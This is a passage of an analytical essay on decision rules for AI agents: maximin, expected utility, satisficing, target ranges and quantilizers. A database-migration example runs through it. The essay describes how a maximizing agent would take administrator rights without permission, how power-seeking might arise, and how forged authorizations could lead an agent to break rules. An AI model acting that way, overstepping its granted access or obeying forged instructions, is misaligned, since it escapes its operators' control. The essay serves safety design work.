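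Gardiner builds on John Rawls, who recommended maximin for choosing principles of justice but not as a general rule. Rawls wrote that three conditions favor it. The chooser can't assign probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Sunstein considers the case for maximin under these conditions sound but close to trivial, because people who can avoid a catastrophe by giving up almost nothing obviously should. The choice is difficult when caution requires large sacrifices. For example, eliminating the worst-case scenarios of artificial intelligence would also mean giving up very large gains in health and safety.

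Economists including Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. In the database example, if losing the data has a payoff of −L, Force has a higher average payoff than Wait whenever p is below 4/(10 + L). A larger finite loss lowers this threshold, but never to zero. An agent that refuses to force the migration whenever p is above zero must therefore be treating the loss as infinitely bad.

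Sunstein replies that this calculation needs a probability, and that Rawls was discussing situations without one. I find the reply convincing only for those situations, which Sunstein agrees are rare.

So the objection still applies whenever the agent knows a range for p. If p is known to be between 0.02% and 0.05%, plain maximin still rules out Force, while the rule for sets of probabilities allows it.

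Other critics deny that probabilities are ever missing. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a number to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal such numbers. Sunstein replies that the choices of two Labrador retrievers also reveal probabilities, about cars and strangers for instance, but that this doesn't show the dogs never face real uncertainty. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that all rules for deciding without probabilities are terrible, and that this helps explain why a rational agent always assigns probabilities.

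### Rules that advise against their own use

Pettigrew proposes a different test, in which an agent uses its decision rule to choose among decision rules. If the rule excludes itself, it cannot be correct. Plain maximin passes trivially. Some decisions lead to the worst possible outcome whatever the agent does, so every rule has the same worst case and maximin excludes none of them. Maximin+ also passes.

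The rule for sets of probabilities can fail, as Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, show. One of their examples uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent may face either of two decisions about the next ball:

- £10 if it is red, or £11 if it is black and £1 otherwise. The lowest averages are £3.33 and £1, so the agent bets on red.
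- £1 if it is black and £11 otherwise, or £10 if it is not red. The lowest averages are £4.33 and £6.67, so the agent bets against red.

Now suppose a fair coin determines which decision the agent will face. Before the toss, the two bets it prefers average £5 whatever the color of the ball, while the two it rejects average £6. The same rule therefore recommends one plan before the toss and the opposite choices afterwards. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue more generally that agents who avoid unknown probabilities will, in some situations, get nothing in return for giving up something they could have kept without paying.

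A defender can reply that the agent should choose a whole strategy before the toss and keep to it. It would then take the bets worth £6. Committing in this way is easier for a program than for a person, but the designer has to foresee the decisions, and the agent has to make choices it would reject if it applied its rule at the time.

Plain maximin has a similar problem with sequences of choices. In another of Pettigrew's examples, an agent chooses between a guaranteed 1 and a bet that pays 3 if it rains, then between a guaranteed 1 and a bet that pays 3 if it doesn't. An agent that applies maximin to each choice separately takes the guaranteed payoff both times, for a total of 2, although the two bets together pay 3 in any weather. If it evaluates both choices as one strategy, it takes the bets.

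### Adversaries, irreversible harm and short records

Worst-case planning makes most sense against a real adversary, because the probabilities then depend on the agent's strategy. Suppose 99% of the messages authorizing an agent to break a rule have so far been genuine. If the agent starts to obey all of them, attackers have a reason to send more forgeries, and the genuine share soon falls. An agent that relies on an average of past messages would not account for this, whereas one that uses maximin assumes from the start that the attacker will exploit whatever the agent does.

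When there is no adversary, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the agent gives up by avoiding it. If a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, banning it to avoid the loss makes little sense, even if nobody knows the probabilities. If the database agent has a tested backup, forcing the migration might lose an hour's work, so excluding Force protects very little. Without a backup, the loss is permanent and the argument for caution is much stronger. A designer who wants to protect the data without giving up too much elsewhere can also set a floor for the worst case and pick the option with the best average among those that meet it, as discussed later.

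How well the agent knows the probabilities also matters. Suppose it has records of 20 forced migrations, none of which destroyed data. If the true rate of data loss were almost 14%, a record like this would occur one time in 20. If the agent treats 14% as the upper limit and plans for the worst rate within it, Force averages about −5, so the agent chooses Wait. It would need 81 migrations without data loss to bring the limit below 3.6%, where Force becomes better than Wait. Even then, the record is useful only if future migrations resemble past ones, and the agent can't assume that when an attacker may be holding the lock.

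## When should an agent maximize expected utility?

Maximin judges a strategy by its worst outcome alone. An agent that maximizes expected utility counts every outcome in proportion to its probability. If P(ε) is the probability of environment ε, the expected utility of a strategy σ is

EU(σ) = Σ P(ε) × u(σ, ε),

and the agent chooses the strategy with the highest total. In the database example:

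- Wait: 0.60 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 = 6
- Force: 0.60 × 10 + 0.35 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5
- Stop: 0

Wait comes first without a tie-break, because it gets credit for succeeding when the lock clears.

This calculation requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not just how they rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10, carrying one is worth 5 and getting wet is worth 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 compared with 4. If the same outcomes are worth 8, 4 and 2, they rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

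Scoring destroyed data at −100 means that the operator would accept forcing at the deadline only if the chance of losing data were below 1 in 11. At exactly 1 in 11, the expected utility of forcing is 10/11 × 10 − 1/11 × 100 = 0. In our example the chance at the deadline is 1 in 8, which is too high, so the agent reports failure.

### Long-run averages and axioms

One traditional argument for choosing Wait, even though Force does at least as well in 95% of cases, is that the average matters in the long run. Over 1,000 independent tasks, an agent that always uses Wait can expect about 6,000 points, while one that always uses Force can expect about 4,500 because of occasional disasters. By the law of large numbers, the average payoff per task will almost certainly be close to the expected utility if the series is long enough.

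But many decisions come up only once, and repeated ones may not be independent. If the agent destroys a company's only database in one migration, it can't carry out any later migrations of that database.

Leonard Savage's argument of 1954 also covers single decisions. Savage proposed axioms for an agent's preferences among acts, which correspond to our strategies. The agent must be able to compare any two acts (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). His best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same result whenever some event occurs, the choice between them should depend only on what happens when the event doesn't occur.

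Wait and Force have the same result when the lock clears, so only environments 2 and 3 should matter to the choice between them. Maximin violates this principle because it ranks the two equally, since the unavoidable disk failure is the worst case for both.

Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if it had probabilities and utilities and maximized expected utility. The probabilities come from its preferences between bets. If the agent would rather win a prize when the lock clears than when it doesn't, it considers clearing more likely than not.

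However, the proof requires the agent to have preferences among some very strange acts, such as the encyclopedia's example of an act that brings total bliss if a plague kills everyone and total misery otherwise. An agent can also choose as if it had probabilities without having them.

### The argument from sure losses

A common argument for the axioms in discussions of AI is that agents that violate them can be exploited. Suppose an agent starts with an apple. It prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps it has its apple back and is three pennies poorer. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, so, on this argument, it will avoid such losses and therefore behave like an expected-utility maximizer.

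Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects this argument for three reasons. First, it doesn't support all of the axioms. One of the usual axioms, continuity, requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of a terrible outcome for the chance of a better one. An agent that would rather report failure than take any risk with the data, however small, violates continuity. Someone could charge it a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be a bad bargain, but the agent gets a lower risk in return, and nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees it a loss.

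Second, competent agents may remain exploitable. Companies whose boards decide by majority vote survive in competitive markets, even though majority voting can produce cycles like the one with the fruit. To exploit a cycle, a trader has to know about it and be able to offer the right swaps. Lying to the agent is often easier, and consistent preferences don't protect it against a forged authorization like the one in Zhang's experiments. Making preferences consistent also takes effort that developers could put into other abilities.

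Third, even if an AI did maximize expected utility, we could infer nothing about its behavior from that alone, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. The agent with the fruit is a maximizer if it values a banana most at first, a carrot a minute later and an apple after that.

Bales concludes that the danger of exploitation will probably push AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially where someone is likely to exploit them. This is a prediction, but a designer can also treat exploitability as a defect. The argument gives designers little reason to give up an absolute safety limit, however, since such a limit can satisfy every expected utility axiom except continuity.

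### How easily the choice changes

Small changes to the numbers are enough to make Force the better strategy.

| Version of the example | Wait | Force | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 6 | 4.5 | Wait |
| Destroyed data costs 60 instead of 100 | 6 | 6.5 | Force |
| Environment 3 has probability 3%, environment 2 has 37% | 6 | 6.7 | Force |
| Success counts 1, everything else 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 | Force |

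Force beats Wait when 10 × P(environment 2) is greater than the cost of destroyed data × P(environment 3). With the original probabilities, Force wins if that cost is below 70. With the original payoffs and environment 1 still at 60%, Force wins if the estimated chance of environment 3 is below about 3.6%, so an agent that estimated it at 3.5% instead of the true 5% would force the migration.

In the last row, the agent maximizes the probability of completing its task and is as reckless as a best-effort agent with a yes-or-no goal. An expected-utility maximizer is therefore only as cautious as its utilities and probabilities make it. If a designer forgets to include some kind of harm, the agent ignores that harm when choosing what to do.

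Errors in the estimates also don't cancel out, because the agent chooses the strategy with the highest estimate. Suppose the agent knows that Wait is worth 6. It also has five ways of forcing the migration, each really worth 4.5, but its estimate for each is equally likely to be 2 points too high or too low, independently of the others. The estimates are correct on average, but there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one is 6.5. The agent then chooses a method with that estimate, expecting 6.5 but getting 4.5 on average.

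Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It gets worse as the agent considers more options, since a longer list is more likely to contain a large overestimate. An agent could correct for this by moving each estimate towards a typical value, but it would need a good idea of how unreliable its estimates are. Another response, discussed in the next section, is to limit how hard the agent optimizes.

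More data doesn't always determine the probabilities either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work, but then has to treat patients whose blood pressure has been changed by another drug. Two causal models fit everything observed so far, but they disagree about which treatment is better for the new patients. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds 80% of the time and the second 20%. Under the other, the figures are 40% and 80%.

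Bellot and colleagues use the example to show that outside observers can't always predict what an AI will choose. It also shows that an agent's past data may leave open which choice is best. The database agent has this problem if its logs come from operators who forced migrations only after checking that doing so was safe. The logs might contain no losses, but the agent could learn little from them about forcing a migration without checking.

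### From dominance to probabilities

Best effort on payoffs ignores probabilities, but in a finite table it is closely connected to expected utility. A mixture chooses among several strategies at random, as the traveller did with a coin. A strategy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that give every environment a positive chance if and only if no strategy or mixture dominates it. David Pearce proved this for two-player games in 1984, as *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) recounts. The result still holds when the environment consists of several other agents, provided that the probabilities may treat their actions as correlated, as in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025).

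Suppose an agent has three strategies, with payoffs (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) in two environments. Neither of the first two dominates the third, because each pays less than the third in one environment. But if the first environment has probability p, the first two strategies average 10p and 10(1 − p). At least one of these averages is 5 or more, so the third strategy, which averages 4, never has the highest average payoff. Choosing between the first two by tossing a fair coin averages 5 in both environments, so this mixture dominates the third strategy. If the third strategy paid (6, 6), no mixture would dominate it, and it would have the highest average payoff for any p between 0.4 and 0.6.

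For the easy direction of the proof, suppose that a mixture of strategies dominates σ. If every environment has positive probability, the mixture has a higher average than σ, so at least one strategy in the mixture does too. Therefore σ does not maximize the average.

For the other direction, we can plot each mixture as a point whose coordinates are its advantages over σ in each environment. These points form a convex region. If no mixture dominates σ, this region doesn't overlap the area where every advantage is positive, so a flat surface can separate the two. The slopes of this surface, scaled to add up to 1, are probabilities under which no mixture has a higher average than σ. Some of these probabilities may be zero, but with finitely many strategies we can tilt the surface so that all are positive.

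A maximizer may choose a dominated strategy if it assigns zero probability to some environments. If the agent is certain that the lock won't clear, Wait and Stop both average 0, so it may choose Stop. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) explains that a strategy is ruled out for all probabilities, including zeros, only if a mixture beats it in every environment. The coin toss beats (4, 4) in every environment, but nothing beats Stop in all of them.

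In the original table, Wait is the best strategy if environment 2 is less than ten times as likely as environment 3, and Force is best if it is more than ten times as likely. In our example it is seven times as likely. Best effort on payoffs allows both strategies because it doesn't specify this ratio. It also allows a few strategies that no maximizer would choose, such as (4, 4), unless the designer also compares strategies with mixtures of strategies.

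With infinitely many strategies, the connection is weaker. Suppose the agent can choose any nonnegative payoffs x in the first environment and y in the second, as long as x² + y² = 1. The choice (1, 0) is undominated because every other choice has a lower payoff in the first environment. But if the second environment has any positive probability, a small enough increase in y raises the expected payoff. At a probability of 1%, for example, choosing y = 0.01 raises it from 0.99 to about 0.99005. So (1, 0) maximizes the expected payoff only if the second environment has probability zero.

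In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) prove an exact replacement for the finite result. Their paper is about the welfare of different people, but the same mathematics applies to environments. An undominated option is one that survives several rounds of maximization, with each round breaking the ties left by the previous one. Early rounds may give some environments no weight, but the last must give weight to all of them.

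Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, keep to a single round and allow probabilities that are positive but smaller than any ordinary fraction. With these, the connection between admissibility and Bayes optimality holds for statistical decision problems in general.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

An expected-utility maximizer can give up a great deal for a remote chance of a huge gain. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and receives 2ⁿ units of utility if this takes n tosses. Each possible n adds 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, so the expected utility is infinite, and a maximizer would give up any finite amount of utility to play.

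Suppose the database agent gets a message promising a payoff of 10 billion if it forces the migration. If the agent gives the promise a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, the expected utility of Force rises by 10 to 14.5, well above that of Wait. Bales points out that an agent facing such an offer should consider whether the sender is lying and whether there are better ways to pursue the same payoff. Considering these questions makes the agent harder to cheat, but it may still neglect its task to pursue whichever remote possibility looks best.

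The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes two simple remedies, one of which is to cap utilities. If no payoff can exceed 10, the promise adds almost nothing. But if the designer also caps losses at −100, the agent will treat destroying ten databases as no worse than destroying one.

The other remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. This is dangerous for an agent that takes the same small risk many times. If it ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, it will ignore a 1-in-20,000 chance of destroying data, and over 20,000 such tasks it has about a 63% chance of destroying data at least once.

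### Risk aversion

Expected-utility theory represents caution through the utilities it assigns to outcomes. If a person prefers one cup of coffee to a coin toss between none and two, the theory implies that they value the second cup less than the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone might enjoy both cups equally and still want to be sure of one.

The choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953 make this objection harder to dismiss. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If u is the utility of money, the first preference implies that

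0.10 u(5M) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1M),

and the second implies the reverse. No utilities fit both choices, which together violate the sure-thing principle.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows them. For a strategy with only two possible payoffs, the formula is

worst payoff + r(p) × (best payoff − worst payoff),

where p is the probability of the best payoff and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which gives:

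- Wait: 0 + 0.60² × 10 = 3.6
- Force: −100 + 0.95² × 110 ≈ −0.7
- Stop: 0

Force is now worse than Stop. The agent still forces the migration if the loss from destroyed data is less than about 56, down from 70, or if the chance of environment 3 is below about 3%, down from 3.6%. So risk aversion adds a margin of safety, but a large enough error in either number can still lead the agent to force the migration. If only success counts, risk aversion doesn't help, because 0.95² is greater than 0.60², and the same ordering holds for any r that increases with p.

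Critics point out that agents of this kind may turn down free information and make plans that they later abandon. An expected-utility maximizer never expects to lose from free information. A dry run that distinguished environments 2 and 3 would raise the database agent's average from 6 to 9.5, so the agent would give up as much as 3.5 points to run it. A maximizer therefore has a reason to check before it acts, which is an advantage for safety.

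### Do maximizers seek power by default?

Suppose the database agent could get administrator rights that let it clear the lock safely. Its average would rise from 6 to 10 points, so it would take the rights without permission unless it lost at least 4 points for doing so. Some AI safety researchers argue more generally that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable maximizer will tend to seek it whatever its designers wanted.

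Others doubt that anyone has shown this. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports that Dmitri Gallow does not count power among the goals that are useful for most purposes, and that David Thorstad finds the existing formal arguments insufficient. Tarsney tries to determine exactly how much of the claim is true.

In that analysis, an agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility, but we know nothing about its goals, so we model its utilities as random, with no outcome favored in advance. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first situation extends the second's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even accept a small risk to get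 there. Staying in operation, gathering information and acquiring resources can all increase an agent's power in roughly this way.

Real options are rarely so easy to compare. Suppose there are three outcomes. One kind of power lets the agent rule out any outcome, leaving an even chance of the other two. Another lets it raise any outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the others at 1 gets an expected utility of 1 from the first kind and 4/5 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. Without some information about the agent's goals, we can't tell which kind it will prefer, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can avoid this problem.

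The argument is strongest for an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost certainly. Such power would be attractive to an agent with almost any goal, unless the agent already expects to do very well or the attempt would require giving up too much. In a world with many powerful agents, seeking power is riskier and the argument supports weaker predictions.

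Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and training may well make them averse to taking power. But a designer can't assume that an ordinary task makes an agent harmless. Even the database agent has a reason to take administrator rights unless its utilities include a penalty for doing so.

### Uncertainty and incomplete preferences

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a safe agent needs more than a single utility function. They study a game in which a robot tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person decide.

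In the database example, suppose the lock still holds at the deadline and the agent doesn't know whether the operator has a backup. With a backup, destroying the data has a utility of −20, so forcing the migration has an expected utility of 0.875 × 10 − 0.125 × 20 = 6.25. Without one, destroying the data has a utility of −180, and forcing has an expected utility of −13.75. If the agent thinks a backup is 80% likely, forcing averages 2.25, which is better than reporting failure. But an operator who knows whether there is a backup will approve if there is one and refuse if there isn't, so asking averages 0.8 × 6.25 = 5.

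Asking remains the best option as long as the operator makes the wrong decision less than about 35% of the time. But an agent that is certain of the backup gains nothing by asking, and any chance of a mistaken refusal makes asking worse than forcing. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that if people make mistakes, a robot stays under their supervision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what they want.

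This part of their argument is compatible with expected utility, since the agent that asks is still maximizing an average. Their case for incomplete preferences departs from expected utility. Developers often train language models by having people choose the better of two answers. Someone who can't compare the answers still has to pick one, and may pick the other next time. A robot would interpret this inconsistency as a mistake, and a robot that treats people as unreliable has less reason to let them decide. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want robots to learn several utility functions at once, so that they can represent two options as incomparable. They also want an instruction to shut down to take strict priority over any task, which violates the continuity axiom.

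One reply is that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose someone can't compare a military career with the priesthood, even if the military pays slightly more. That person might swap the better-paid military job for the priesthood, then swap the priesthood for the worse-paid military job. Bales suspects that this argument works for predicting how AI will behave, while Elliott Thornley denies that it does. An agent can avoid the loss by remembering what it gave up and refusing the second swap.

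A more serious problem is that incomplete preferences can permit reckless choices. Suppose the database agent has two utility functions, one in which destroying data lowers utility by 20 and one in which it lowers utility by 180, and no probabilities for which is correct. Over the whole task, Force is worth 8.5 under the first and 0.5 under the second, while Wait is worth 6 under both. A common rule for incomplete preferences lets an agent choose any strategy that is best under at least one of its utility functions, so it may still choose Force. To protect the data, the designer would have to add another rule, such as requiring the agent to ask the operator whenever its utility functions disagree.

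## Is it safer to aim for a result that is good enough?

A maximizer always chooses the option with the highest estimate, so one inflated estimate can mislead it. A satisficing agent accepts any strategy that reaches a set threshold. Whether this protects the database depends on what the threshold measures and how the agent picks among the strategies that pass.

### A rule for limited reasoners

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected that standard theories of choice assume a person can rank every possible outcome and often attach a probability to each. He saw no evidence that anyone does this in a complicated situation. Someone selling a house may have to answer each offer before the next arrives. The seller can set an acceptable price, say $15,000, and take the first offer that reaches it. Chess players simplify in a similar way when they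 look for a clearly won position. In two positions that Simon tried, this left fewer than 100 lines of play to examine, out of roughly 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves.

*Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978) describes two ways to make a hard decision computable. One is to find the best option in a simplified model of the world, and the other is to find a good enough option in a more realistic one. An agent that settles for a good enough option might have time to consider the billing system, whereas optimizing over three environments may use up all its computing time.

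Under Simon's 1955 rule, the chooser first identifies which outcomes are satisfactory, then looks for an action that can lead only to those outcomes. If only a completed migration is satisfactory, the rule requires a winning strategy, which the database agent doesn't have. If a safe failure is also satisfactory, Wait and Stop qualify and Force does not. Later versions of satisficing usually apply the threshold to an average or a probability, so risky strategies can qualify.

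Stopping at the first acceptable option can also protect an agent from its own errors. In the example of the optimizer's curse, a maximizer with five ways of forcing the migration had a 97% chance of overestimating at least one and choosing it over Wait. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 always chooses Wait if it considers Wait first. But if it considers the five forcing methods first, it accepts one of them 97% of the time. The protection comes from the search order, so a designer who relies on it should put the mild methods first.

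### Knowingly choosing less than the best

Simon's seller doesn't know whether a better offer will come. Some philosophers have defended the bolder claim that an agent may rationally take a good enough option even when it knows a better one is available. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) retells Michael Slote's example of a dying man in a fairy tale who gets one wish. He wishes for his family to be comfortably well-off, although he could have wished for more and would have preferred it.

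A house sale shows the difficulty with this claim. In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum points out that a seller may reasonably accept $150,000 instead of waiting for more, but if a buyer writes down two offers, one of $150,000 and one of $160,000, taking the lower one is irrational. If being good enough justified the first choice, it should also justify the second. A maximizer can explain the difference, because waiting takes time and causes worry, so the seller who accepts $150,000 right away is satisficing about money while maximizing overall.

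Tenenbaum nevertheless thinks satisficing has its own role, because most human goals are vague and take a long time to pursue. Someone who wants to run a marathon usually has not decided which one, by what date or how fast, so they have no precise quantity to maximize.

The dispute matters less to a designer than to a philosopher. The score an agent uses may leave out things its operator cares about, and the operator can then have good reason to want an agent that passes up the top score.

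### What the threshold measures

In the database example, Wait succeeds with probability 0.60 and has an expected utility of 6. Force succeeds with probability 0.95 and has an expected utility of 4.5. Stop has a success probability and an expected utility of 0.

| Requirement | Strategies that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least a 50% chance of success | Wait, Force |
| At least a 90% chance of success | Force |
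| Expected utility of at least 4 | Wait, Force |
| Expected utility of at least 5 | Wait |
| No outcome worse than 0 | Wait, Stop |

Raising the required chance of success from 50% to 90% excludes the careful strategy, so an operator who insists on a 90% completion rate has in effect ordered the agent to force the lock, perhaps without realizing it. Raising the required expected utility from 4 to 5 excludes the reckless strategy instead. A designer therefore can't make an agent safer just by lowering or raising the requirement.

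When both strategies are good enough, a satisficing agent can use either. An agent that breaks the tie by picking the strategy with the higher chance of success will choose Force.

### Why a threshold permits extreme means

The post *Agents that don't become maximisers* states the main objection to satisficing as a safety measure. A satisficer accepts any strategy whose expected utility is at least some threshold c. If any strategy reaches c, the one with the highest expected utility does too. The strategy a maximizer would choose is therefore always acceptable to a satisficer, even if it has dangerous side effects.

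A satisficer might also build a maximizer. If the database agent needs a 50% chance of success, it could hand the job to another program with instructions to complete the migration by any means. This meets the requirement easily and may take less effort than working out a careful plan.

In the discussion under the post, one reader asks what would stop an agent from gathering intelligence and resources without limit just to raise its chance of staying within the desired range from 99.9% to 99.999%. The reply is that the goal allows this but doesn't require it. If the goal is an expected utility of at least 0.8, a plan with a 90% chance of a payoff of 1 meets it, even if small doubts about sensors or calculations lower the 90% slightly.

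That reply assumes a threshold that the available strategies can comfortably meet. If the operator demands a 99% chance of success, none of our three strategies reaches that, and the agent can comply only by stronger means, such as taking the administrator rights that would let it clear the lock. An agent told to meet its threshold as reliably as possible is even less safe, because it is maximizing the probability of success.

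### Aiming at a target

One fix is to have the agent aim for about a given amount instead of at least that amount. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes agents that try to bring the expected total of some measured quantity into a given range. More of the quantity need not be better. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit in total, oranges or apples, for at most one euro each.

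The planner first works backwards from the end of the task to find, for every state and every action, the lowest and highest expected total that the agent could still achieve. For one quantity and a single target value e, the agent can then proceed as follows:

1. Give each available action its own target, which is the achievable value closest to e.
2. Pick one action whose target e₋ is at or below e, and one whose target e₊ is at or above it.
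3. Take the second action with probability (e − e₋)/(e₊ − e₋) and otherwise the first. If both targets equal e, either action will do.
4. See which state results, and set a new target at the same relative position in that state's range as the old target had in the action's range.

If the agent's model is correct and e was achievable at the start, the expected total is exactly e. Step 3 makes the two targets average to e, and step 4 preserves that average. The low end of an action's range is the probability-weighted average of the next states' low ends plus what the agent gains on the way, and the same holds for the high end. So if the target is one third of the way up each next state's range, the average of those targets plus the gain is one third of the way up the action's range. Working backwards from the last step extends the result to the whole task.

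Suppose the database agent's target expected utility is 5. If it waits, its expected utility can range from 4.5 (if it always forces the migration when the lock holds) to 6 (if it never does), so 5 is one third of the way up. If the lock is still in place at the deadline, forcing averages −3.75 and reporting failure scores 0, so the agent's target at that point is again one third of the way up, at −2.5. To average −2.5, it must force the migration two thirds of the time. Its overall expected utility is then 0.60 × 10 − 0.40 × 2.5 = 5, as guaranteed, but it destroys data in 3.3% of tasks, although it could have scored higher by never forcing.

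So utility is a poor target, because an agent can lower average utility by doing damage. The method works better with several quantities that each describe one aspect of the result. Dima and colleagues show that a designer can set a minimum probability for each desirable event and a maximum for each undesirable one. The agent then aims for a target region instead of a single number. With d quantities, the planner needs d + 1 reference strategies whose average results surround a point in the target region. Its computing time grows linearly with the number of possible transitions and polynomially with d.

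For the database, the two quantities are the probability of a migration and the probability of lost data. Three strategies can serve as references: Stop, with results of (0, 0), Wait, with (0.60, 0), and Force, with (0.95, 0.05). If the designer asks for at least a 50% chance of success and at most a 1% chance of lost data, Wait qualifies, and so does a mixture that uses Force up to one time in five and Wait otherwise. If the designer asks for 90% success with the same cap, the agent would have to use Force at least 86% of the time, which would destroy data in 4.3% of tasks. The planner can find out before it acts that no strategy meets both requirements, and report this to the operator.

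An agent can meet a target on average and still go to extremes. A heating system that must keep an average of 20°C could alternate between 0°C and 40°C. *Agents that don't become maximisers* acknowledges that a target range still allows an agent to mix an extreme strategy with a uselessly inefficient one. Because many pairs of actions would work in step 2, Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variance low or resemble a known default way of working. Another of their criteria, "disordering potential", measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it malfunctioned or tried to. They advise against minimizing any of these measures outright, since that would bring back the problems of optimization, and propose using them only to make some actions more likely than others.

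Agents with target ranges have odd preferences too. Suppose an agent must keep its expected payoff between 4 and 6, and its options are worth 0, 5 and 10. Someone will remove one option at random, and the agent must plan a choice for each pair that could remain. If it doesn't randomize, only two plans average between 4 and 6, and both are cyclic. One picks 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, and the other does the reverse. No maximizer of the payoff would choose that way. Unlike an expected-utility maximizer, such an agent may also benefit from ignorance. For example, an agent that wants its estimate of some probability to stay between 40% and 60% has a reason not to watch a video that would settle the question.

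The guarantee assumes that the agent has a correct model of a finite task in which no state recurs, but agents that learn from experience have only approximate models. Dima and colleagues report preliminary experiments suggesting that an agent can learn the reference strategies when it has a single quantity to track.

### Choosing from the better part of ordinary behavior

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different fix called the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The agent starts from a baseline, a list of actions with the probability that, say, a human would take each. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones that make up a fraction q of the total probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its baseline probability. With q = 1 it imitates the baseline, and as q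 shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions that people sometimes take.

Let γ(a) be the baseline probability of action a, and P(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Because the agent discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

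Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary level. This holds for every kind of harm, including kinds the designer never thought of, because the agent's instructions do not include any measure of harm.

Suppose engineers in the database agent's position use Force 1% of the time, Wait 69% and Stop 30%. Suppose also that the designer has made the familiar mistake of counting only success, so the agent ranks Force first.

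| Fraction q | Uses Force | Succeeds | Destroys data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1% | 42.4% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 60.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 63.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 95% | 5% |

At q = 0.1, the top tenth of the baseline consists of the 1% who force and 9% who wait, so the agent forces the migration 10% of the time, exactly the limit. By q = 0.5 the agent no longer gives up immediately, and lowering q further increases success only by increasing risk. At q = 0.01 the agent always forces the migration, so the protection is gone. If the designer had scored destroyed data correctly, Wait would rank first and the agent would always wait at any q up to 0.69.

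Taylor shows that no rule with the same protection achieves a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. To limit every conceivable harm to 1/q times its ordinary level, a rule must keep the probability of each action a at or below γ(a)/q, because that action might be the only harmful one. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility within those limits by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as they are allowed. The limits also mean that if people almost never hand a task to an unrestricted optimizer, a quantilizer seldom will either.

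Drawing n actions from the baseline and taking the best is a simple way to get nearly the same effect. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, so its probability of being chosen is at most n times its baseline probability. With ten draws, the database agent would use Force with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

### Where the baseline comes from

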